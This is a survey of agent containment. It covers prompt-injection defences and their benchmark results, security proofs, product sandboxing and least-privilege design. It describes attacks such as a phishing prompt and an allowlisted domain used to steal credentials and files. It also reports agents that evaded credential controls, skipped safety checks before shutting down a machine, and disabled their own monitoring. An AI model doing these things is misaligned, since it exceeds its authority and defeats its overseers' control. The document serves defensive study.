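The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.18%, or about 18 successes in 10,000 such attacks. The same method gives a range of 0.17% to 1.62% for the four successes on AgentDojo and 1.85% to 5.19% for the 16 leaks on AgentLeak.

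Even the 0.18% upper limit may be too low, because the 2,000 attacks, 400 in each of five styles, may not be independent. If the styles were so similar that four of them added no information, the test would amount to 400 trials, and the upper limit would rise to 0.92%. No such interval applies to the 25 hostile requests, because Ma and Schmid chose them to cover particular mistakes rather than sampling them from a larger population.

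A zero is also uninformative if the attacks would have failed anyway. A positive control guards against this by showing that the attack works when nothing blocks it. The undefended runs in the model comparison above are positive controls. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal on its own, as if the user had requested it, to check that the agent can achieve it. The CapSeal tests of unauthorised use lacked a successful control, while Corvic's test of its vault had one for GitHub.

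*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator that checks every tool call just before it runs. One check traces whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced the call, and the other determines whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. A third component adjusts the response, for instance by restoring a blocked call that the user authorised. The ablation tested all eight combinations of these three parts on 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. On the cases from Agent Security Bench, attack success was zero in every combination, including the one with no defence, so these cases cannot show which parts work.

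The AgentDojo cases were more informative. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time. Tracing and the authority check each reduced this to zero when used alone, so attack success rates did not distinguish between them, but task completion rates did. The agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with no defence, 64.6% with the authority check alone, and only 13.6% with tracing alone.

### Attackers who change their approach

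Confidence intervals apply to attacks like those in the sample, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but fails against others. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers can add new attacks, and they sometimes count a case as a failure of the defence if any attack in a collection succeeds. Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo runs used a single fixed style of attack, so they do not measure resistance to an attacker who studies SecureClaw and adapts.

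Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of PACE. For each of 30 AgentDojo cases, an automated search had up to 50 attempts and could revise its text after each failure. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent, and in nine of these the first success came from text the search had generated. It never succeeded against PACE. The 95% interval for zero successes in 30 cases reaches 11.4%, so this is weak evidence about the exact success rate.

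The record of blocked calls is stronger evidence. The agent attempted the attacker's action 157 times and PACE blocked every attempt, so the search was still misleading the model and the mediator was preventing the harm. But all 30 goals required something the user had not authorised, so the test does not cover attackers who pursue a harmful goal through permitted actions.

In the larger benchmarks, which used fixed attacks, PACE did not always stop every attack. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded in every case without a defence and in 8.1% of cases with PACE. On Agent Security Bench, the corresponding figures were 81.1% and 8.8%.

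### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every attack within its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* borrows the security game from cryptography to construct such proofs. The game defines what the attacker may do, such as inspect the model, tamper with its training data or plant text in its input, and includes a rule, φ, that determines whether each result is acceptable. A system is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible advantage.

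A separate completeness game applies the same rule without an attacker. An agent that does nothing would be hard to attack but would fail this game, just as it would fail a benchmark's ordinary tasks. The rule can combine several requirements. For example,

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

means that a result must be both helpful (φ₁) and harmless (φ₂). A designer can then assign the requirements to different components and prove each part separately.

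Writing φ is difficult because, as the paper acknowledges, no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose agent. AgentDojo avoids the problem with a hand-written check for each task. SecureClaw's proof requires requests to be "approved" rather than "acceptable", because software can verify approval. The proof therefore does not cover approved requests that turn out to be harmful.

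The proof also assumes that no attacker controls the trusted components. Ma and Schmid list what would fail if an attacker took over each one. A compromised gateway could reveal the protected data and misrepresent requests to the policy engine. A compromised policy engine could approve forbidden actions, and a compromised executor could carry out any action.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the software that researchers tested. Li and colleagues proved their results for a strict version of PACE but ran all their experiments on a more permissive one. The permissive version can restore a call that the tracing check blocked, and it can repair a call without rechecking the result. The proofs cover its actions only when those actions meet the strict version's conditions, so the version that scored well on benchmarks lacks the full guarantee.

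### Why auditing a tool is not enough

A company could try to avoid run-time checks by auditing each tool before the agent may use it. Li and colleagues use an email skill to show why this can fail. The skill's code always sends whatever text the model supplies, and written instructions tell the model what to put in the email. A harmless version specifies a fixed template, while a malicious version tells the model to copy in a credential. Both versions have the same code and tool interface, so auditing only those would not reveal the difference.

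What matters is how the agent behaves with the skill in every situation it might meet. If K is the skill, c is a context containing everything else the model sees, and μ(K, c) is the resulting distribution of possible behaviour, this is the whole family

Beh(K) = { μ(K, c) : c is a possible context }.

An audit of K cannot list this family, because attackers can supply part of c after the audit. Li and colleagues consider an audit that gives the same verdict to a safe skill and to one that reveals a secret in a context an attacker can create. They prove that no sound admission process that relies on that verdict can exempt either skill from run-time checks.

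Audits are still useful despite the theorem. They can catch plainly malicious code, and the theorem does not apply to an audit that can tell the two skills apart. But the final check has to happen just before an email is sent, because the email's text, the user's request and the record of what the agent has read are not all available until then.

### Measuring each layer

Companies often combine several controls, which makes it hard to tell how much each one adds. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured this with 2,000 artificial requests. There were 1,093 attacks of eight kinds and 555 legitimate requests. The rest were harmless in intent but broke an access rule. A request went ahead only if its credential was valid, it satisfied the policy, the software that would run it passed an attestation check, and its risk score was low enough.

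| Controls | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on the user's role | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Role rules, with each customer's data kept separate | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| External policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 |
| External policy and credential check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 |
| External policy and attestation check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 |
| All of the above | 823 (75.3%) | 26 |

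Most of the improvement over role rules came from keeping customers' data separate, which an ordinary access list can do. Across ten sets of requests, the external policy blocked another 2.3% of attacks on average, but it also refused about 4% of legitimate requests.

The credential and attestation checks appear redundant in the table because of how Ali and colleagues generated the requests. Every request with a bad credential also came from altered software, so either check caught it. When they made the two faults independent, 92 compromised requests passed the policy across the ten sets. The credential check caught 61 of these, the attestation check caught 58, and together they caught all 92. The attestation was simulated in software, without isolated hardware.

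The overall percentages are weak evidence about real attacks, because Ali and colleagues wrote both the requests and the rules. The differences between kinds of attack are more useful. The full system blocked every attempt to exceed a role's permissions or reach another customer's data, but 57.9% of memory poisoning attacks and 46.6% of prompt injections succeeded because those requests used permitted tools on permitted data. Lowering the acceptable risk score from 75 to 60 would have blocked 92 more attacks but also refused 77 more legitimate requests.

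Ali and colleagues also tested a simple gateway on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. The gateway allowed an action only if the destination appeared in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and it required matching words in the request for high-risk actions such as deletion. The researchers replayed the tool calls that would achieve each attacker's goal instead of running a model. This was possible for 588 pairs, and the gateway blocked 523 of them (88.9%). It allowed every call needed for 91 of the 97 user tasks.

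These figures are not comparable with SecureClaw's 0.64% because the replay assumes an agent that always obeys the attacker, while undefended GPT-4o mini carried out the attacker's goal in less than a third of cases. Replay also cannot show whether an agent would find another route after a refusal, or whether it would finish its ordinary tasks.

The attacks that got through sent harmful content to acceptable destinations, such as a phishing link to a real colleague. Five of the six tasks that the gateway disrupted involved inviting a new person to Slack using an email address the agent had found on a web page. Adding such addresses to the directory would fix those tasks, but Ali and colleagues warn that a manipulated agent could then use the gateway's refusal message to get an attacker's address added too.

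## Containment in products and how it has failed

Products reveal mistakes that benchmarks miss, because benchmarks only include attacks that somebody thought to write. Several companies have published accounts of their mistakes. The most detailed is Anthropic's, published in May 2026. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandboxing products lack thorough documentation, praised it as an exception.

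### Three ways to isolate an agent

Anthropic isolates the agent differently in each of its three main products: the chat service claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work.

| Product | What the agent's code can reach | What enforces the limit | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | A container on those servers | No lasting workspace and no access to local files |
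| Claude Code | The user's files, with changes only in the project folder and no network by default | The operating system, with exceptions that the user approves | Having to understand the commands it asks to run |
| Claude Cowork | The folder the user selects | A virtual machine | Waiting for a full virtual machine to start |

On claude.ai, the agent's files disappear after each session. The agent can add up the figures in an invoice that a clerk pastes into the chat, but it cannot search the clerk's disk for last month's invoice. The main security risk is therefore to Anthropic's own servers and to other customers whose code runs there.

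Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and command line to be much use. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox in which the agent can work without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and network traffic, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and get network access.

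A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides, command by command, whether the sandbox applies, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can still get a command to run without it. Developers can at least read the commands they approve, but Anthropic does not expect office workers to do so, and it designed Cowork's boundary not to depend on their judgement. Cowork's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. Cowork's virtual machine receives only a limited per-session token, which the company can revoke without affecting the user's own access. Users can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files in it but not delete them.

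In Cowork's first version, the agent's whole loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed MCP servers onto the host, partly because some of them need to reach databases there. Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the agent's code. But the virtual machine does not restrict the MCP servers on the host, so Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

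### Approval fatigue

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts dates from the spring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

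The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue. People do seem to read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

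A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to allow without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report a smaller effect at the coding tool Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They rejected virtual machines because of their slow startup and memory use. At first the agent kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked, so they had to change how it learns about refusals. Both percentages measure interruptions, not safety. Users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but neither company reports whether they do.

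Auto mode instead has a language model judge each action that could do real damage. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have added little.

The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but it consists of actual mistakes rather than commands written for a test.

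Auto mode became the default for most of Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August. It can miss a dangerous action, so it supervises the agent but does not contain it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Failures that the boundary did not stop

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a settings file in the folder before asking, and the file could contain commands that ran automatically. Later checks came too late to prevent any harm from those commands. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

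In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could get instructions to a Claude agent through its user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The prompt contained routine instructions, along with one to collect cloud credentials from the employee's computer and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

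The high success rate comes from one prompt and is weak evidence of how often phishing would work in general. Anthropic's other defences look for actions the user did not request, but here the user had requested them. An approval prompt would have gone to the same user, whom the attacker had just deceived. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request. When staff discussed the phishing prompt on Slack, somebody noticed that internal agents read Slack too. They added a marker to the conversation so that they would know if an agent read it.

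The third failure involved Cowork's allowlist, the list of internet domains it may contact. Cowork needs Anthropic's own service to run, so the list included that service's domain. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account on the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination domain was on the list.

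### An approved domain grants everything behind it

Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now describes each entry as a grant of capability because the agent can use every function available at that domain. For example, a company might let its agent contact a file-sharing service to download invoices. If the rule names only the domain, the agent can also upload the company's files to a stranger's account there.

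Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. According to Claude Code's documentation, its built-in proxy checks the name of the requested host but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot determine which account a request uses. Users who need to check the account have to supply their own proxy.

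The problem extends beyond Anthropic. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that a ready-made list of approved domains for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes several routes for leaking data. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks that use these routes. The risk arises only if a user turns on internet access, because the list is for Codex's cloud version, which by default has no access while the agent is working.

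A company can narrow each entry. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that ties each permitted destination to particular programs. If only the company's invoice program may contact the file-sharing service, a script that the agent writes cannot. However, the rule would not stop the invoice program from uploading to the wrong account.

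### Home-built mediators

The failed allowlist proxy was Anthropic's own software. The established components, such as the hypervisors that run the virtual machines and the operating system's filters, held up across all three products, and attackers have been testing those for much longer. Anthropic therefore advises other developers to be wary of custom components, and before launching code execution on claude.ai it focused its security review on the parts it had built.

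This advice is hard to follow completely. A standard hypervisor cannot determine which Anthropic account a request should use, so someone has to write a component that can. Anthropic's fix was another custom proxy. It runs inside the virtual machine because, from Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

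GitHub runs its agents for maintaining software projects alongside three trusted containers, which hold the custom parts its design depends on: a firewall, a proxy for traffic to the model and a gateway to the tools. GitHub also trusts the underlying hardware and operating system, and its guarantees don't cover covert channels.

While GitHub's agents run, they can read a project and queue proposed changes, but they cannot change the project directly. After an agent stops, ordinary software discards any change of a type that the workflow's author did not allow, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A misled agent could fill the queue with pointless proposals, but if the limit is three, at most three would get through.

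Coding agents also need compilers and other programs, and reinstalling them all inside the container would have taken more work and required approving more destinations. GitHub instead lets the agent read the host machine's files but not change them, and hides selected folders. The safety of this compromise depends on hiding the right folders.

### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install software on employees' computers that watches for suspicious behaviour. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not see what the agent was doing. The virtual machine used to contain the agent also blocked the monitoring software, which could see only a single closed process. Anthropic now lets administrators export records of the agent's activity, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

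OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex for its own developers in a sandbox whose administrator settings the developers cannot override. Codex can contact approved domains, must ask before contacting unfamiliar ones, and cannot contact those on a blocklist. Codex itself logs the user's requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. These logs can help explain why a file changed, for instance, whereas ordinary security software would record only the change. If the monitoring software reports that Codex did something odd, an AI system uses the logs to work out what the user had asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis.

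OpenAI's article describes no failures and gives no figures on how often the controls stop anything. It is useful as a description of a design but provides little evidence of how well the design works.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In August 2026, after a year of running it in production, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal described four incidents that had changed its design, none of which involved an attacker.

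| What the agent did | What made it possible | What Microsoft does now |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out how to log in to GitHub after its token expired, got a researcher to complete the login, and stored the new tokens | It could read the source code of the program controlling it | Runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine and adds credentials outside it |
| Sent a test image to a public website that extracts text from pictures | It had open network access | Blocks outgoing traffic by default |
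| Found a customer's credential, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | The model could read the credential | Is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results |
| Shut down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks, because a similar shutdown had been safe before | The action took a path that the approval policy did not cover | Requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions |

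In the first incident, the agent bypassed the software that was supposed to control which credentials it received. Mehta and Agarwal, who summarise their approach as "The environment is the policy," point out that adding more checks to the same program would not have helped, because the agent could also read, change or stop those checks.

The fourth incident shows the limits of that approach. The agent had legitimate authority to shut down machines, and no secret leaked. It should have stopped and asked for help when a logging service failed partway through the safety checks, but a network boundary could not have detected that it needed to stop.

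Microsoft's current rule lets the agent read without approval but requires a person to approve every change. This is safe if the person pays attention, but it risks the same fatigue that Anthropic measured. Mehta and Agarwal complain that someone who must approve every action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They are building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could let the agent restart a test machine automatically if it has clearly stopped responding, but would require approval for the same command if the machine were critical or a safety check had failed to run. They call this the least settled part of the design.

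A whole team shares one Azure SRE Agent, which also gives Microsoft a problem that personal agents don't have. A junior employee could exceed their own permissions by asking the agent to act, or by teaching it something that affects an administrator's later session. This would make the agent a confused deputy. To prevent this, the platform sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the user's role before it starts reasoning, so the agent can never have more authority than the person it is acting for.

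Two gaps appeared even after the redesign. An action that Microsoft had blocked through one tool was still possible through another, which is a failure of complete mediation. An MCP server could also expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. Anthropic similarly warns that the owners of remote tools can alter them at any time. Microsoft has fixed both gaps, but it does not report how many incidents occurred or how many tasks the agent completed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

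### Incidents outside these accounts

OpenAI disclosed in October that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were able to change the monitoring, so in Microsoft's terms it was within their reach.

OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that advanced models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Test environments therefore need containment too, even before customers use the agent.

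Companies do not always report such incidents promptly. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the posts and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

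## How containment compares with least privilege

Security engineers would have recognised many of these failures fifty years ago. Anthropic's allowlist gave Cowork more authority than its work required, and Microsoft's agent could still perform a blocked action through a second tool. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against both mistakes in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), they set out eight design principles, a year after Saltzer had listed five in an article about the Multics time-sharing system. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered the principles as a way to make flaws rarer and less serious. They called the principles warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one isn't necessarily wrong, but its builders should look harder at that part.

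### The eight principles applied to agents

| Principle | What it requires | Agent containment |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the authority that the job needs | Strains it |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access to every object | Strains it |
| Fail-safe defaults | No access unless a rule permits it | Follows it |
| Economy of mechanism | Protection simple and small enough to inspect | Strains it |
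| Open design | Security that doesn't depend on a secret design | Follows it |
| Separation of privilege | Two independent keys or conditions, where feasible | Follows it |
| Least common mechanism | As little machinery as possible that all users share | Breaks it |
| Psychological acceptability | Controls that people can easily use correctly | Strains it |

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Both reasons apply to agents. If an agent can read only one invoice and a contract leaks, investigators can rule that agent out. But the principle allows a program only the privileges "necessary to complete the job", so somebody has to know the job before granting them. Companies often grant too many privileges even to ordinary software. *Towards Elastic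 Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A mediator can identify the agent that sent a request but not whose text prompted it, so the agent can still be a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six places to put the check. A check next to the model has the most information about the task but is easier to bypass than one inside the email service, which can often identify only whose credential was used. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files but cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical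 of systems that store and reuse the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does.

Containment follows fail-safe defaults closely. SecureClaw's executor does nothing if a check fails, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred denying by default because somebody soon notices a rule that wrongly refuses access, while normal use may never reveal one that wrongly allows it. This reasoning is a little weaker for agents, because an agent that meets a refusal may finish the job another way without telling anyone, so a wrong refusal can also stay hidden.

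Economy of mechanism matters because people don't discover unwanted access paths by using a system normally, so they have to inspect the code line by line. Containment helps by removing the language model, which nobody can inspect this way, from the trusted computing base. But the mediators that replace it can grow large, and some of them learn. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which automatically changes its rules for releasing a user's personal data according to how earlier tasks went. Such rules are hard to inspect in advance, so the design also includes a firewall with fixed rules.

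The other four principles raise fewer new problems. Researchers publish their containment designs and keep only the keys secret, as open design requires. Requiring both a policy engine and a manager to approve a payment follows separation of privilege, though the Bybit theft showed that the same deception can fool several signers. Containment breaks the principle of least common mechanism when a single gateway or vault serves a whole company, because a flaw affects everyone. Companies accept this because one gateway is easier to inspect than many. A design is less psychologically acceptable when it depends on people reading approval requests.

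The list omits an important requirement, secure information flow, which means control over where data can go after a program has read it. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agent products and identified the principles each one violated. Six violated least privilege, but all 11 violated secure information flow. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this requirement separately, as "putting strings on information". In their example, a taxpayer gives income details to an adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems could do this in 1975, and those that could did it incompletely. FIDES's labels are an attempt to do it for agents.

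### Why an agent's authority is hard to list in advance

A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent has no such developer, and its user describes the task in a sentence. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent now needs permission to read it but not to write. Clearing the agent's context and choosing new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its context, the system has to choose new permissions while a stranger's text may already be influencing the agent.

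One model can also act as almost any program. An engineer can study a payroll program and conclude that it never needs the customer database, but can't conclude this about a language model, because the next request might be about customers. Even a single add-on function, or skill, has no fixed set of necessary permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

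Finally, an agent's behaviour changes with what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads new code while running, as a web browser does on every page. Browsers manage the risk because the website's owner chooses which scripts to load, and the browser can tell where each script came from. Agents often discover instructions during a task, such as how to use an unfamiliar tool, and have no reliable record of who wrote them. Blocking all such instructions would make the agent much less useful.

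None of these difficulties is entirely new. Saltzer and Schroeder called changes in authority during use a severe complication, and an office worker's tasks also arrive as language. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that agents are easier to restrict than people in one respect. Companies never adjusted employees' permissions for every task because it would have taken too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can choose the permissions in milliseconds.

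### Access lists, roles and capabilities

Three common ways to grant such permissions are access control lists, roles and capabilities. An access control list belongs to an object, such as a file, and names everyone who may use it. A role gives the same permissions to everyone who does a certain kind of work. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early relative of the role, the protection group, which lets a list name a group instead of each member. A capability works like a ticket, so a program that presents it may use the object it names.

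| | Access control list | Role | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting authority for one task | Change the list on each object | Assign a role, usually broader than the task | Hand over a reference to each object |
| Withdrawing it | Remove a name from each list | Remove the role | Difficult if the holder has made copies |
| Finding out who has access | Read the list | Read the role's members and permissions | Search for every copy |

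Noyan measured how much unnecessary authority agents keep when their permissions are set by role. The test used 100 written requests to six departments of an invented company. There were 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, each worth one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31 points. Giving each department a role removed 27.9% of these points on average. Adding a small language model that chose permissions from the text of each request raised the reduction to 84.4%.

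The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it also counts permissions that the agent needed and did not get. This happened in 23 of the 100 tasks, although Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should stay below 10%. All the requests were harmless, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the text of a request could make the model grant too much. A role would still limit what any single request can obtain. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this combination, with a role as the upper limit and narrower permissions for each task.

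Capabilities suit delegation because an agent can give a helper a narrower version of its own authority. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a confidential contract and has a second agent format the result. The second agent's capability lets it edit the text and send it to the user. If the second agent tries to follow a hidden instruction in the contract to send the terms to an outside address, software outside the model blocks the attempt.

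Each capability covers certain kinds of data L, operations O and destinations S, and a number d limits how many more times agents can delegate it. A new capability must satisfy

L_new ⊆ L_old, O_new ⊆ O_old, S_new ⊆ S_old, and d_new < d_old.

Its purpose must also fall within the old one. An agent can therefore pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

DelegateGuard also deals with the old problem of withdrawing capabilities. Agents hold only identifiers, and trusted software keeps the actual permissions in a table. Cancelling an entry also cancels everything agents have delegated from it, so a helper cannot continue after the user stops the task. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar remedy, in which each capability points to a separate record that the owner can destroy.

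Two openly available models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 runs with longer conversations, it reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

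Capabilities also do not limit how an agent combines permitted actions, a gap that *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes in traditional access controls. FORGE addresses this by checking the agent's history, and other new systems apply several kinds of limit at once. For example, the runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) allows an operation only if the agent's identity, its capabilities, any limit on the task and the remaining budget all permit it. The runtime separately checks where the data may go.

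### The argument for containment

The case for containing an agent rests on four premises:

1. Everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through a mediator.
2. The agent cannot alter the mediator or its policy.
3. The policy allows only what the user wants.
4. The agent can still do useful work under that policy.

If all four are true, the agent is useful and cannot do anything the user does not want, however the model behaves.

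Parkinson and colleagues' design assumes that every effect passes through a mediator, and they call this its most demanding assumption. A mediator can account for the credentials it has issued, but a tool may hold others that the mediator has no record of. Browser agents are especially hard to mediate because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to limit their effects.

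A designer doesn't have to find every route, however, if the agent starts with none. When network access is off by default, a forgotten route stays closed until somebody opens it. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to websites. The agent's clicks can affect a website only through those messages. This is a good way to control ordinary network traffic, but it does not cover timing signals or anything the agent persuades a person to do.

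**The agent cannot alter the mediator.** An agent that can change a mediator's settings may not need to break the mediator. The coding agent Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without approval, so hostile text could lead it to give itself more permissions. Keeping such files where the agent cannot write to them solves that problem. Flaws in the mediator's code are harder to rule out, particularly as models become better at finding them. The best response is to keep the mediator small. Parkinson and colleagues think the trusted component in their design, which issues credentials, is simple enough to verify formally, but they have not yet built that component.

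The premise that the policy matches what the user wants is the weakest of the four, because people and models can both misread a vague instruction when they turn it into rules. DelegateGuard can stop agents from exceeding the authority in the initial grant, but it cannot correct a grant that was too broad.

A supporter of containment can reply that the match need not be exact. A rule against paying strangers is worth having even if the agent can still choose the wrong supplier. People can also read a faulty rule and correct it, which they cannot easily do with a faulty tendency in a model. This reply is convincing, but it weakens the conclusion, because the agent can now do some things the user does not want, as long as somebody has decided to tolerate them.

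**The narrowed agent is still useful.** Let N be the actions a task needs, P the actions the policy permits and W the actions the user would accept. The premises about the policy then require

N ⊆ P ⊆ W.

Nobody knows N or W exactly in advance. Making P smaller reduces the risk of an unwanted action, but it also makes the agent more likely to lack something it needs, as happened in Noyan's 23 tasks. Frustrated users may then grant broad permissions to get the work done, which restores the risk.

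The usual answer is to start an agent with little authority and add more on request, so that a missing permission delays the task instead of making it fail. AgentSandbox creates a temporary agent for each task and gives it only the personal data that the task seems to require. If releasing more data looks risky, the system can ask the user to justify it. This works well only if such questions are rare, because frequent ones cause approval fatigue.

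### An agent that answers refund requests

A customer service agent might read customers' messages, look up their orders, issue refunds and write replies. Nearly all its tasks have the same form, so a company can write most of the policy before any customer gets in touch. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a similar example about people, in which an airline might let reservation staff cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, but not print a list of everyone on a flight.

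*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a role such as "support assistant" is too broad, because the right permissions depend on the customer and the state of the case. A capability for one order would fit better. When a logged-in customer opens a case, trusted software could let the agent read that customer's order and refund it once, to the original card, for no more than the purchase price. The software would take the customer's identity from the login, not the message, so nobody could get another person's refund by claiming to be them.

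The premises about enforcement are easy to satisfy here because the agent needs only a few operations and the mediator can run on a server that the agent cannot change. The agent remains useful, since staff can handle unusual cases. The policy is less complete, because if a customer falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken, the agent may issue a refund that satisfies every rule. The company can cap each refund and the daily total, but it cannot write a rule to identify false claims.

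The agent's replies can also leak data, because they go to a permitted destination that an outsider can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof covers exactly this situation, so restricting destinations cannot prevent a leak. The company can instead limit what can leak by letting the agent read only that customer's records. If those records include a private note that staff suspect the customer of fraud, the agent could still reveal it.

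### An agent that writes software

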